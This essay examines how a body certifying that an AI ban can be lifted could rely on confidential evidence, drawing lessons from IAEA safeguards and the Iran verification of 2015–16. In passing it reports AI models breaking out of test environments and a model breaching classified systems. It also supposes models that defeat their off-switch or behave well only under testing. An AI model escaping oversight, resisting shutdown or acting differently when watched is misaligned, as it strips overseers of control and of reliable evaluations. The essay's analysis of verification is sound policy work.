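# How a decision to lift AI restrictions can use evidence that cannot be published

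## Why a decision to lift an AI ban would rest on evidence that cannot be published

A ban on general autonomous AI would prohibit building or running AI systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work and act for long stretches without a person directing them. No country has such a law, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress, and Alex Sobel MP introduced another in the UK Parliament. Many people who want a ban also say when it should end, usually once the technology is safe enough. Somebody then has to judge whether that condition has been met. The certifier is the body that makes this judgment or formally advises on it. It could be a regulator, a panel of scientists or an international agency.

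A certifier would have to rely on unpublished evidence that outsiders almost never see, such as how a company trained its model, where its defences are weak, and what someone who wanted to start an epidemic could learn from the model. Publishing some of this evidence would cause the harm that the ban exists to prevent, but if it is withheld, everyone else has to take the certifier's word. Nuclear inspectors, sanctions officials and panels that review virus research have all faced a version of this problem.

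### What a ban would restrict and what a certifier would have to show

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build smarter-than-human AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, while AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow. Aguirre wants the strictest rules for systems that are strong in all three properties. Many other systems would remain legal, and the web edition mentions passive "oracles" that answer questions without acting, narrow systems, and general systems at human but not superhuman level.

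Under Aguirre's scheme, the developer of a system strong in all three properties would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan before training began. Before deployment, it would need a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. The developer would also have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, controllability, an off-switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and resistance to malicious use. Aguirre would prohibit training or running any model above a fixed amount of computation (10²⁷ operations to train it, or 10²⁰ per second to run it) until states agreed to lift the cap. He suggests that provable safety guarantees might justify raising it.

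Most of those requirements produce evidence that is awkward to publish. A developer has to describe its defences to show that thieves cannot steal a model, and testers have to record every way they tried to defeat the off-switch to show that it works. A mathematical proof of safety would cause less difficulty, because outsiders could check the reasoning themselves. But Aguirre also writes that no method exists, even in theory, for making an AI system reliably value what people care about. A certifier using anything like present techniques would instead weigh test results and expert judgment.

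The legal definitions add to the difficulty. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the same bill as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability. A model that only equals human performance fits the first description but arguably not the second. The UK bill's definition depends on whether a system could endanger national security by neutralising or getting around "relevant human authorities", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). To show that a model falls outside that definition, someone would have to test it against those authorities'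 defences and record where the defences failed.

The US bill has no provision for lifting its ban on superintelligence. Its separate pause on other advanced AI ends when a new federal agency has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone could see whether the agency exists and has written its rules. Models would then need approval, and it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a particular model deserves it.

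### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known published conditions for lifting an AI ban come from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025; full text in the institute's press release, Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute lists 134,015 signatures. A second coalition repeated both conditions in the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026 (The News International, *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration*,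 2026).

One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called the proposal a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense" (Castanet, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*). If he is right, the conditions for lifting the prohibition matter more than the prohibition itself. But the Statement is a single sentence, and the signatories do not say who would measure the consensus or how broad it would have to be.

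Secret evidence directly hinders the first condition, scientific consensus. Scientists come to agree by examining each other's methods, repeating the work and looking for flaws. If only a dozen people may read the test results, the certifier can obtain agreement only from that group, which it probably chose. Letting more people read them would broaden the consensus but make a leak more likely. Experts also disagree about evidence that is already public. In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed an open letter after a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures. Neither camp seems likely to persuade the other unless both can see the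 underlying records.

The second condition, public support, depends on the first, scientific consensus. In a US poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. Still, if most people are waiting for scientists to agree, whatever blocks a scientific consensus also holds back public support. Uninformed support is a further problem, because someone who backs the end of a ban without knowing that the testers had a serious reservation has not agreed to what will actually happen.

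Political theorists have long argued about this sort of conflict. *On combating the abuse of state secrecy* (2007) follows Dennis F. Thompson in treating it as a conflict within democracy, not one between democracy and an outside force. Secrecy is usually defended as necessary. A contributor to the American Philosophical Association's blog (2026) sets out the most careful version of this defence, in which citizens' right to accountability gives way only when the danger passes some threshold. The contributor doubts that this argument succeeds even for national security.

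Acting on unpublished evidence is harder to justify when lifting an AI ban than when responding to an attack. A government facing an attack has to act before it can explain itself, whereas a certifier can usually leave the ban in place while it looks for a way to publish its reasons. Waiting deprives people of whatever benefits the forbidden systems would have brought, and the argument for waiting is much weaker if a rival state is thought to be cheating. Without such an emergency, whoever wants to lift the ban should have to explain why.

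### Three kinds of unpublished evidence

Proprietary evidence is information whose release would help a company's competitors. Suppose a developer claims that its model obeys shutdown commands because of the way the company trained it. The certifier cannot judge the claim without the training method, but publishing the method would give rivals the information they most want. Companies that expected publication would tell the certifier as little as the law allowed. Government evaluators could hold this material safely, and so could auditors who agree not to work for a rival. The need for secrecy fades fairly fast. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation required for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the methods behind large models become outdated at a similar rate, a method worth protecting today will have little commercial value in a few years.

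Evidence is security-sensitive if publishing it would help an attacker or expose intelligence sources, whether or not a government has classified it. For example, Persuasion's opinion piece *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Outsiders cannot check this claim because they do not know which systems he meant, what the test conditions were or how much help the model had. Publishing those details in full would show attackers how to break in.

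Such findings can be entrusted to officials with security clearance and the engineers who have to fix the security flaws. Access also depends on nationality. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked US laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Much of this secrecy can end once the flaws are fixed, so the 400 scientists asked for a registry of security incidents that would eventually become public. Intelligence sources are an exception, because an informant may stay at risk for life.

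Hazardous research consists of findings that could help someone cause serious harm. To learn whether a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, testers ask it to, and if it succeeds, the transcript is a set of instructions. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. The evidence that a removal had worked would be just as dangerous, because it would include the prompts that came closest to bringing the capability back. A trade secret mainly needs to be kept from a few rival firms, but this evidence would be dangerous in the hands of any malicious reader. A security clearance alone would not qualify someone to assess it, since only a specialist can tell whether the instructions would work. The evidence would also need to stay secret for a long time. Engineers can patch software within weeks, but a working recipe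 for a pathogen stays dangerous until someone develops a vaccine or treatment, and perhaps after that.

Some evidence is sensitive for more than one reason. A model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, are a company's most valuable property. They also matter for security because, as Aguirre notes, anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. A company therefore has a reason to describe a commercial secret as a security risk, since officials will question that claim less and protect the information for longer. A certifier can limit this by stating which kind of harm justifies each omission.

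### What the public may lack

The public may lack the evidence, the reasoning that led from it to the decision, or the knowledge that anyone withheld something.

People can accept not seeing the evidence if the certifier publishes its findings and reasoning. It could report, for example, that testers made 500 attempts to get a model to disable its own off-switch, that two succeeded, and that the rules allowed none. Readers could then debate the standard without seeing the attempts. If the certifier also withholds its reasoning, even readers who trust its facts cannot tell whether it applied the legal test or a looser one of its own. Publishing the reasoning is seldom as dangerous as publishing the evidence, so a certifier that withholds both should explain separately why it withheld the reasoning.

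The legal scholar David Pozen writes about the third gap in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), where he complains that writers on government secrecy had paid little attention to how secrets are structured. He sorts secrets by how many people know they exist, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they know it. He calls a secret deep when a small group of similar officials hides the fact that it is hiding something, and shallow when the public understands that officials are denying it particular information. Real cases lie on a continuum between the two.

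Deep secrets do the most damage to trust, partly because nobody can contest them. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010), a blog post for people who use the US Freedom of Information Act, points out that requesters cannot easily ask for a document they do not know exists. Nor can a legislator easily demand a briefing on a missing test, or a scientist offer to review it, without knowing about it. Deep secrets also reduce trust in what the certifier did publish. If it marks every omission, readers can trust that an unmarked page is complete. Once they discover one unmarked omission, they have to wonder about every other page, including the complete ones, and the certifier cannot reassure them without opening its files.

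*Secret Law* (2018), an article on laws that governments keep from the public, lists first among its proposed reforms that there should be no secrets about the scope of what is secret. This principle can be hard to follow, because admitting that a finding exists sometimes reveals what it is. Pozen's answer, as Unredacted summarises it, is to disclose secret activities in general terms and let other branches and agencies oversee the details. A certifier could state that it relied on one security finding about power grids without saying which grid or what the flaw was. Unredacted found Pozen's tolerance of a middle ground between disclosure and secrecy "very troubling". Even so, people who see a general notice know that there is something to ask about.

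### Who has to believe the decision

A certifier can share part of what it knows in a few ordinary ways. A redaction removes specific passages from a document before publication, and some AI laws already regulate this. A material redaction removes something that bears on whether the document's conclusion is right, such as a failure rate. Removing a tester's name is usually not material. A public summary is a publishable account of what the unpublished evidence shows and how it affected the decision. In a closed session, officials or legislators question witnesses without the public or press present. A cleared reviewer is an outsider whom the certifier allows to read the unpublished evidence under a duty of secrecy.

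These tools work better for some audiences than for others. Legislators wrote the conditions and will answer to voters for the result, so they need to know that the certifier applied the law as they passed it. They can question the weak points in a closed session, but they cannot repeat what they heard, and few of them could judge a technical safety case unaided. A cleared reviewer who works for the legislature rather than the certifier would help them judge it.

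A public summary will leave many scientists unconvinced, because they want to see the methods and raw results and have a chance to repeat the tests. Reviewers from their own field who are cleared to see the evidence might persuade them, but only if those reviewers are free to disagree publicly, since apparent unanimity could otherwise hide dissent.

Competitors have narrower concerns. A company whose model is next in line wants assurance that the certifier will not leak its secrets and that the firm ahead of it did not get an easier test. Publishing the test criteria in advance addresses much of this. Competitors also gain by casting doubt on a rival's approval, so their objections need checking.

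Rival states are the hardest to convince. Aguirre argues that an international agreement needs strong verification, so that each party knows the others are not secretly going ahead. A rival government has little reason to trust another country's certifier, and rival governments are the ones from which that certifier most wants to keep its security findings. Aguirre proposes that AI chips report their computation directly to an international agency. That would show how much computing a country was doing, but not whether the resulting system was safe. He also suggests that the United States warn other countries that it may end its own pause if they do not adopt similar ones. The evidence for ending the pause on those grounds could be intelligence about foreign computing centres, which the United States would be reluctant to show to anyone, especially the country it was accusing.

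Most citizens would never read the test records even if they could. They need the reasons for the decision in plain language, the names and interests of the people who saw the evidence, a list of the kinds of information withheld, and any dissent. How much the certifier's approval should change their minds depends on how likely the certifier would have been to approve an unsafe system, which is hard to judge if it has never refused anyone.

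## How the IAEA draws public conclusions from confidential inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its system of inspections and accounting, called safeguards, covers about 190 countries. Every year the agency announces its conclusions about them but keeps nearly all the evidence confidential, much as an AI certifier would have to.

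The public learns how much evidence the IAEA collects, but not what a particular camera recorded. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 on-site checks, collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

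### What a state declares and what inspectors check

Most countries under safeguards have a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA based on a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153, which is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A state with such an agreement sends the agency a first report on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme, except ore still being mined or processed. It then reports every change within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurs. Under paragraph 8 of the model text, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs.

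The accounting works much like a shop's stocktake. The state divides its sites into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator measures everything that enters and leaves. At intervals the operator counts what is physically there and compares it with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. The books show 205 kg, but a count finds 204.2 kg, so 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate to within 1 kg, the gap could easily be measurement error, whereas a gap of 3 kg would need an explanation. Paragraph 30 requires the agency's technical conclusion to state the amount unaccounted for, the period and the limits of accuracy. A small gap limits how much material anyone could have taken, though it does not prove that nobody took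 any.

Inspectors then check the state's figures. They compare its reports with the operator's records, make their own measurements, take samples, and seal containers so they can tell if anyone has opened them. On routine visits they can visit only "strategic points" that the agency and the state agreed in advance. The state can also object to a particular inspector, but if it keeps refusing inspectors, the director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency. If the agency thinks it still has too little information, it can seek a special inspection with wider access, but it must consult the state first.

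At this stage, the state and the plant's operator know what they declared and where the inspectors went. Within the agency, only staff who need the information for their work may see it. Other governments and the public see nothing yet.

### The duty of secrecy

INFCIRC/66 contains the older secrecy clause. Under paragraph 13, the agency must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and its staff may not disclose secrets they learn through their work. Paragraph 14 prohibits the agency from giving safeguards information to any state, organisation or person, with a few exceptions. The Board and the relevant staff may receive specific information when they need it. The Board may also publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards, and further information if all the states directly concerned agree.

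Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 keeps the general prohibition and the exception for the Board and staff, but it tightens the rule on publication. Even summarised information about a state's nuclear material can be published only if the Board decides to publish it and the states directly concerned agree. Read literally, this gives a state a veto over what the public learns about its material, a point that later became central to Iran's complaint.

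Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol (model text INFCIRC/540), which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access, an inspection arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. Article 14 covers the protection of sensitive information during transmission. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, including rules for handling information, staff employment conditions, and procedures for alleged breaches.

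The Board endorsed the main rules of that regime in March 1997 and added to them later. A state may ask the agency to classify a document as safeguards confidential, and the agency cannot then declassify it without that state's consent. An AI certifier should be wary of copying this consent rule. A company has good reason to want a say in when its trade secrets are released, but a permanent veto would also let it hide an embarrassing test result long after the commercial reason for secrecy had gone.

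### How a managed access visit could work

Suppose the agency wants to check that a privately owned metalworking factory contains no undeclared uranium. One hall also contains a machine whose design the company wants to keep from competitors. (The factory is an invented example, but the legal steps follow Article 7.)

When the agency asks to enter the hall, the state requests managed access. Article 7 allows this for three purposes: to prevent the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. Here the state relies on the third. The agency cannot refuse outright, because the two sides have to make arrangements once a state asks.

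They might agree that the company will cover the machine before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors would follow a marked route, measure radiation, look inside storage containers, and wipe surfaces for dust that a laboratory could test for traces of uranium. They would not photograph the machine or read its manuals. If they glimpsed part of it anyway, Article 15 would require the agency to protect what they had learned.

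The cover is a problem if it is large enough to hide a container of uranium. The inspectors could ask to take a radiation reading beneath it, or to have a company engineer lift one side at a time. If the state rejected every such option, the agency should record the question as unresolved, even if the visit was polite.

The older agreements contain similar provisions. Under paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, inspectors can examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, so the state does not have to send it to Vienna. Paragraph 46 allows a state to request a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process step. Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves that step without learning how it works.

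Both methods depend on keeping the secret separate from the answer the inspectors need. For example, inspectors can check for uranium on the floor beside a machine without understanding how the machine works.

### What the Board sees and what the public sees

The agency's secretariat, its permanent staff, analyses the samples, records and images, then reports to the Board. Some reports cover all countries for a year, and others cover a single case, such as Iran. They contain much more detail than the public conclusions but still leave information out, because under paragraph 5 the Board may receive specific information only as far as the agency's work requires.

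The Board can later release ("derestrict") a restricted report. One report on Iran from the IAEA (2026) is marked as derestricted on 10 June 2026. A report restricted to governments may also become news within days. By 4 June, Reuters had seen a confidential report on Iran that the agency had sent to member states, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). This may have been the same document. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) shows that another confidential report reached the press earlier in the year.

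Some documents about how inspections will work stay confidential too. In September 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo with Iran's foreign minister on how inspections would resume. In a statement from the IAEA (2025), he said the document was not public because it dealt with implementing safeguards, and that he would describe it only "in general terms". Outsiders could not tell from his statement exactly what access the inspectors had been promised. In 2015 the agency had also relied partly on confidential arrangements when it closed its file on Iran's past weapons work.

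Keeping the terms of access secret does more damage than withholding a measurement, because readers need those terms to judge how much to trust a clean result. If they know that inspectors could enter every building except one, for example, they can take that gap into account. An AI certifier could usually publish its terms of access to a model, including any part of the system that the developer kept off limits, without publishing the tests themselves.

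### What the public conclusion means

Each year the IAEA publishes a short safeguards statement that groups states by what the agency could conclude about them. The strongest result, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. A weaker conclusion covers only the material that the state declared, and a government could account for all of that material while running a second, secret programme.

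To rule that out, the agency has to look for things missing from the declaration, and the Additional Protocol gives it more ways to do so. The IAEA reported that it applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could draw a conclusion only about the declared material.

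The latest count, for 2025, is also 75, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which adds that the agency was still evaluating 63 other states with both agreements in force. Almost half of the states that have accepted the agency's strongest set of legal tools therefore do not yet have its strongest conclusion. The agency has not finished the work needed to draw that conclusion for them, so its absence does not make them suspects.

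For 2025, the agency reached a safeguards conclusion for Ukraine but not the broader conclusion. It found no indication of a proliferation concern, although conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented it from verifying some material that the country had previously declared. For Iran, the agency could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities because inspectors could not get to it.

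The IAEA also draws no conclusion about another group of states, because their agreements with it are out of date. These states have little or no nuclear material and signed an early version of the "small quantities protocol", which suspends many of the usual duties. The IAEA has explained that the early version suspends even the duty to send a first report on all nuclear material. The agency therefore lacks the evidence to vouch for these states, though it has no particular reason to think they are cheating.

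An AI certifier should publish incomplete results, as the IAEA does. Section 1 raised the problem of a certifier that has never refused anyone. That problem is smaller for the IAEA, because readers can see which states it would not vouch for and roughly why, but they still cannot check its conclusions about the states that satisfied it.

States value a good result enough to advertise it. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates announced it had received the highest assurance for a fourth year. The desire for a good result gives governments a reason to cooperate beyond their legal duty. It would also give AI companies a reason to press a certifier for its top rating, especially if the rating made a banned product legal to sell.

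### Iran's complaint about leaks

In February 2021 Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharib Abadi, wrote to Grossi to complain that the agency was failing to protect Iran's secrets. The letter appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021; INFCIRC/954). Iran had made a similar complaint in September 2005, when it said the Western media always obtained the director general's restricted reports before the Board met.

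Part of the complaint is that too many people can read the reports, which the agency distributes through a website called GovAtom. Gharib Abadi wrote that more than 1,000 users from all the member states had access, including people who had left their countries' missions but still had active accounts. He wanted the agency to limit access to Board members and mark the reports "confidential" instead of "restricted distribution". He also accused a former senior official of breaching confidentiality and asked for an investigation.

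Iran also objected to what the agency deliberately includes in its reports. It said the reports gave quantities of nuclear material down to the gram and described how facilities were built and operated. It argued that the detailed arrangements attached to its safeguards agreement allowed the agency to publish only totals in broad units and a list of facilities, and that the Board could not publish a report on Iran without Iran's consent.

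The wording of paragraph 5 gives Iran a reasonable case against publication. Its case for keeping details from the Board is weaker, because the same paragraph allows the Board to receive specific information when the agency's work requires it. The Board may need more than a total in broad units to decide whether a state has broken its agreement. Letting a state veto any publication about itself also has a drawback, because the state would use the veto most when the findings were bad.

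Many outsiders want the agency to publish more. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a US research group, complained that the agency still reported little more than a list of Iranian sites "affected by the attacks" of the previous year, though information about the damage was already public. The institute also objected that the agency did not report what it had observed about the condition of known centrifuge factories, and wanted the Board to order fuller reports.

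The agency could be both careless about who reads its reports and too cautious about what it puts in them, so complaints from both sides don't show that it has the balance about right. Better control of user accounts would help with the first problem without making the second worse.

Iran also argued that states will cooperate only if they trust the agency to keep secrets. This argument clearly serves Iran's interests, but it is partly right. A state must declare its nuclear material whether or not it trusts the agency. Trust matters more for help that a state could withhold without breaking any rule, such as a tip about a neighbour's hidden site. An AI certifier would likewise need companies' trust if it relied on them to volunteer accounts of their own failures.

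A leak could also lead to physical harm. In its 2005 letter, Iran asked the agency to bear in mind the threat of armed attack on its nuclear facilities, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked several of them. The attacks make Iran's concern harder to dismiss as an excuse, though they don't show that leaked reports helped anyone choose a target.

Iran's proposal for a confidentiality commission, modelled on one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is probably the most useful of its 13 proposals for an AI certifier. The commission would monitor how the IAEA protected information, settle disputes about breaches and recommend improvements. With a similar commission, an AI company that suspected the certifier of a leak could complain to a separate body.

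### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference is that the IAEA can measure what it is looking for, while nobody has a comparable unit for AI safety. The IAEA's main objective under INFCIRC/153 is to detect in time any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and uranium, and two laboratories that test the same sample should get similar answers.

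The IAEA's counts of nuclear material are useful even when inspections break down. In June 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA's Board that the agency could not verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and that Iran had not allowed inspectors into its most sensitive sites for a year (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The agency did not know where the uranium was, but it could still state publicly how much it was unable to verify.

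The IAEA can also express how serious the gap is. INFCIRC/66 converts enriched uranium into "effective kilograms" by multiplying its weight by the square of its enrichment. If all 440 kg were enriched to 60%, the highest level Iran has produced, the total would be 440 × 0.6², or about 158 effective kilograms. INFCIRC/153 allows more than one routine inspection a year only at facilities that hold or handle more than five effective kilograms.

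An AI certifier that lost access to a model halfway through testing could not make such an exact statement. It could report that it had finished 300 of 500 planned tests, but the remaining 200 might have included the only one that would have revealed a serious danger. A low failure rate would also be less reassuring than a kilogram of missing uranium, because a weapon needs more than a kilogram, whereas a single failure by a sufficiently capable AI system could be disastrous by itself.

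Managed access also works only partly for AI. In the invented factory, the company's secret machine had nothing to do with the inspectors' question. With AI, the secret is often what the certifier most needs to understand, such as the training method behind a claim that a model obeys shutdown commands. A certifier that agreed not to look at the method could still test the model's behaviour, but the model might behave well in tests for reasons that do not apply in ordinary use.

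The IAEA's methods are much better suited to enforcing a ban than to deciding whether to lift one. During a ban, inspectors could count chips, seal machines and compare a data centre's records with its electricity use. These checks deal with quantities and locations, and need not reveal what a company is computing.

The broader conclusion is the part of the system most like a judgment about AI safety. The agency cannot weigh material it has never found, so it has to gather many kinds of evidence and decide whether they are consistent with a hidden programme. This is slow, and the agency often declines to reach a conclusion. But it knows what to look for, because the materials and equipment needed for a weapon are well understood. A certifier looking for dangerous behaviour in a new kind of AI system might not know in advance what that behaviour would look like.

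The IAEA also repeats its judgment every year. If it is wrong about a state, it may discover the error at the next inspection and withhold the conclusion the following year. A certifier that wrongly lifts an AI ban may be unable to correct the mistake, because reimposing the ban will not recover model weights that other people have already copied.

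## Iran in 2015 and 2016, when sanctions were lifted on a partly confidential verification

Unlike most of the IAEA's yearly conclusions, its reports on Iran in 2015 and 2016 had immediate consequences, because several governments had promised to lift sanctions once the agency confirmed that Iran had taken certain steps. This makes Iran the nuclear case that most resembles a decision to lift an AI ban.

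The agency had to judge whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons in the past, which Iran denied, and to check that Iran had cut back its current nuclear programme. The judgement about past work relied much more on confidential evidence and caused most of the public argument, but the more damaging secret was about the check on the current programme.

### From the road-map to sanctions relief

On 14 July 2015 Iran and six world powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), under which Iran would limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On the same day Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed a separate document, the IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015). It set deadlines for settling the questions about past weapons work.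 Iran had to give written explanations by 15 August, all meetings and visits had to finish by 15 October, and Amano had to deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

The road-map also mentioned two "separate arrangements" that the agency did not publish. One covered the outstanding questions in general, and the other covered Parchin, a military complex where the agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon.

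Amano visited Parchin on 20 September and sent the Board his assessment on 2 December. On 15 December the Board voted unanimously to close the matter. Its resolution, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Work* (2015), noted that Iran and the agency had carried out all the road-map's activities on schedule.

The Board did not say that Iran's answers were satisfactory, and several were not. The road-map required Iran to answer by certain dates but set no consequences for evasive or false answers. An AI company could comply with a similar rule by answering every question about a dangerous test result on time, even if its answers explained nothing.

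The second job ended on 16 January 2016, when Amano reported that Iran had taken the required steps to limit its current programme. His report led to sanctions relief the same day, as he later told the IAEA's Board.

### Intelligence from other governments

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) covers twelve subjects, from detonators to missile design. Much of the evidence came from member states that the agency did not name. An Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor, *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports*, listed US and Israeli intelligence among the sources. Neither government was neutral, since the United States had negotiated the deal and Israel opposed it.

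In 2011 the agency had judged this material to be "overall, credible", mainly because it came from many independent sources that agreed on the technical details, the people involved and the dates. In 2015 it could check a few of the claims directly. One set of documents described three workshops where Iran had supposedly made parts for a nuclear missile payload. Iran showed the agency videos of all three and let inspectors visit the two still operating, and the workshops matched the descriptions. Whoever wrote the documents evidently knew about real workshops, but this does not prove what was made there.

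The agency also changed its mind when evidence proved weaker than it had thought. It had noticed that several kilograms of natural uranium might be missing from a laboratory's accounts, but in 2014 it decided the gap was within measurement error. It also downgraded one of its indications that Iran had made a neutron source, the part that starts a weapon's chain reaction.

Outsiders could not check whether the sources were independent. Two governments might have heard the same story from one informant, or one might have passed it to the other. An AI certifier that relied on intelligence about a foreign laboratory would face the same problem. It could at least publish how many independent sources it believed it had, unless that number would expose someone.

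Iran saw an outline of the case against it, but not all the underlying documents. On 8 September the agency sent Iran written questions on each subject, along with the original grounds for suspicion and a review of what the agency had learned since 2011. In 2008 the agency had told its Board that it could not give Iran some of the documents because the agency had read them without receiving copies. Iran called the documents forgeries, and it could fairly complain that it is hard to disprove a document without examining it.

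Showing evidence to Iran also helped the agency strengthen its case. At a meeting in October 2015, Iran disputed the agency's satellite images of Parchin and produced an aerial photograph of its own. In response, the agency obtained new images from other sources, including a commercial one, and these supported its original view that a large cylinder had stood at the site in 2000.

### How sure the agency was

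The agency concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. They did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills. The agency's confidence varied considerably between subjects, and readers had to infer it from the wording.

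| Wording | Subject | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| "assesses that Iran conducted" | Computer modelling of a nuclear device | The agency believed this happened, although Iran denied it |
| "characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device" | Detonators | They would suit a weapon but also have other uses |
| "does not support Iran's statements" | The building at Parchin | The agency rejected Iran's explanation without proving another |
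| "has not received additional information" | Preparations for a nuclear test | The agency had learned nothing new since 2011 |
| "no credible indications" | Weapons work after 2009 | The agency had no evidence of it that it believed, which does not rule it out |

The agency had information that the cylinder at Parchin was a chamber built to contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosive. That amount would be enough to test how a bomb's core behaves when explosives compress it. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained none of the traces that long-term storage should have left. They did contain two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

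By then the cylinder was gone. After the agency first asked for access in February 2012, satellite images appeared to show workers covering the building, replacing its outer walls and part of its roof, and demolishing five structures nearby. The agency reported that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

The agency kept its raw evidence confidential but published much of its reasoning, which made the result harder to misrepresent. After the Board's vote, President Hassan Rouhani said on television that the IAEA had admitted Iran never strayed from its peaceful path. Anyone could read the assessment and see that this was wrong. The agency also circulated Iran's account, *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). But it officially released the assessment only on 15 December, the day the Board voted, so the public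 had no time to respond to the official text before the decision.

### The argument over "secret side deals"

The US Congress had to review the JCPOA without seeing the two separate arrangements. Opponents said the whole approach relied too much on trusting Iran, according to Al Arabiya's *What the secret agreement between Iran and the U.N. says* (2015). Their suspicion was reasonable even if the arrangements were harmless, because these confidential documents set the terms of access.

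Amano met US senators in early August and refused to show them the documents. In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators* (Amano, 2015), he cited his legal duty to protect safeguards confidentiality. According to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2015), he told reporters that countries would stop sharing information if he broke his promises, and that he had a confidential agreement with the United States too.

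Two weeks later the Associated Press reported the contents of a draft of the Parchin arrangement. In Ynetnews' version of the story, the agency's staff would be "reduced to monitoring Iranian personnel" as those personnel inspected the site. According to the full transcript, the Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran* (2015), Iran would supply photographs, videos and environmental samples, including seven samples from inside one building. It would use its own equipment, with containers and seals from the agency. Two unnamed officials said the draft did not differ from the final agreement. The transcript misstates Iran's official name, so it may contain other mistakes, but what happened at Parchin in September broadly matched it.

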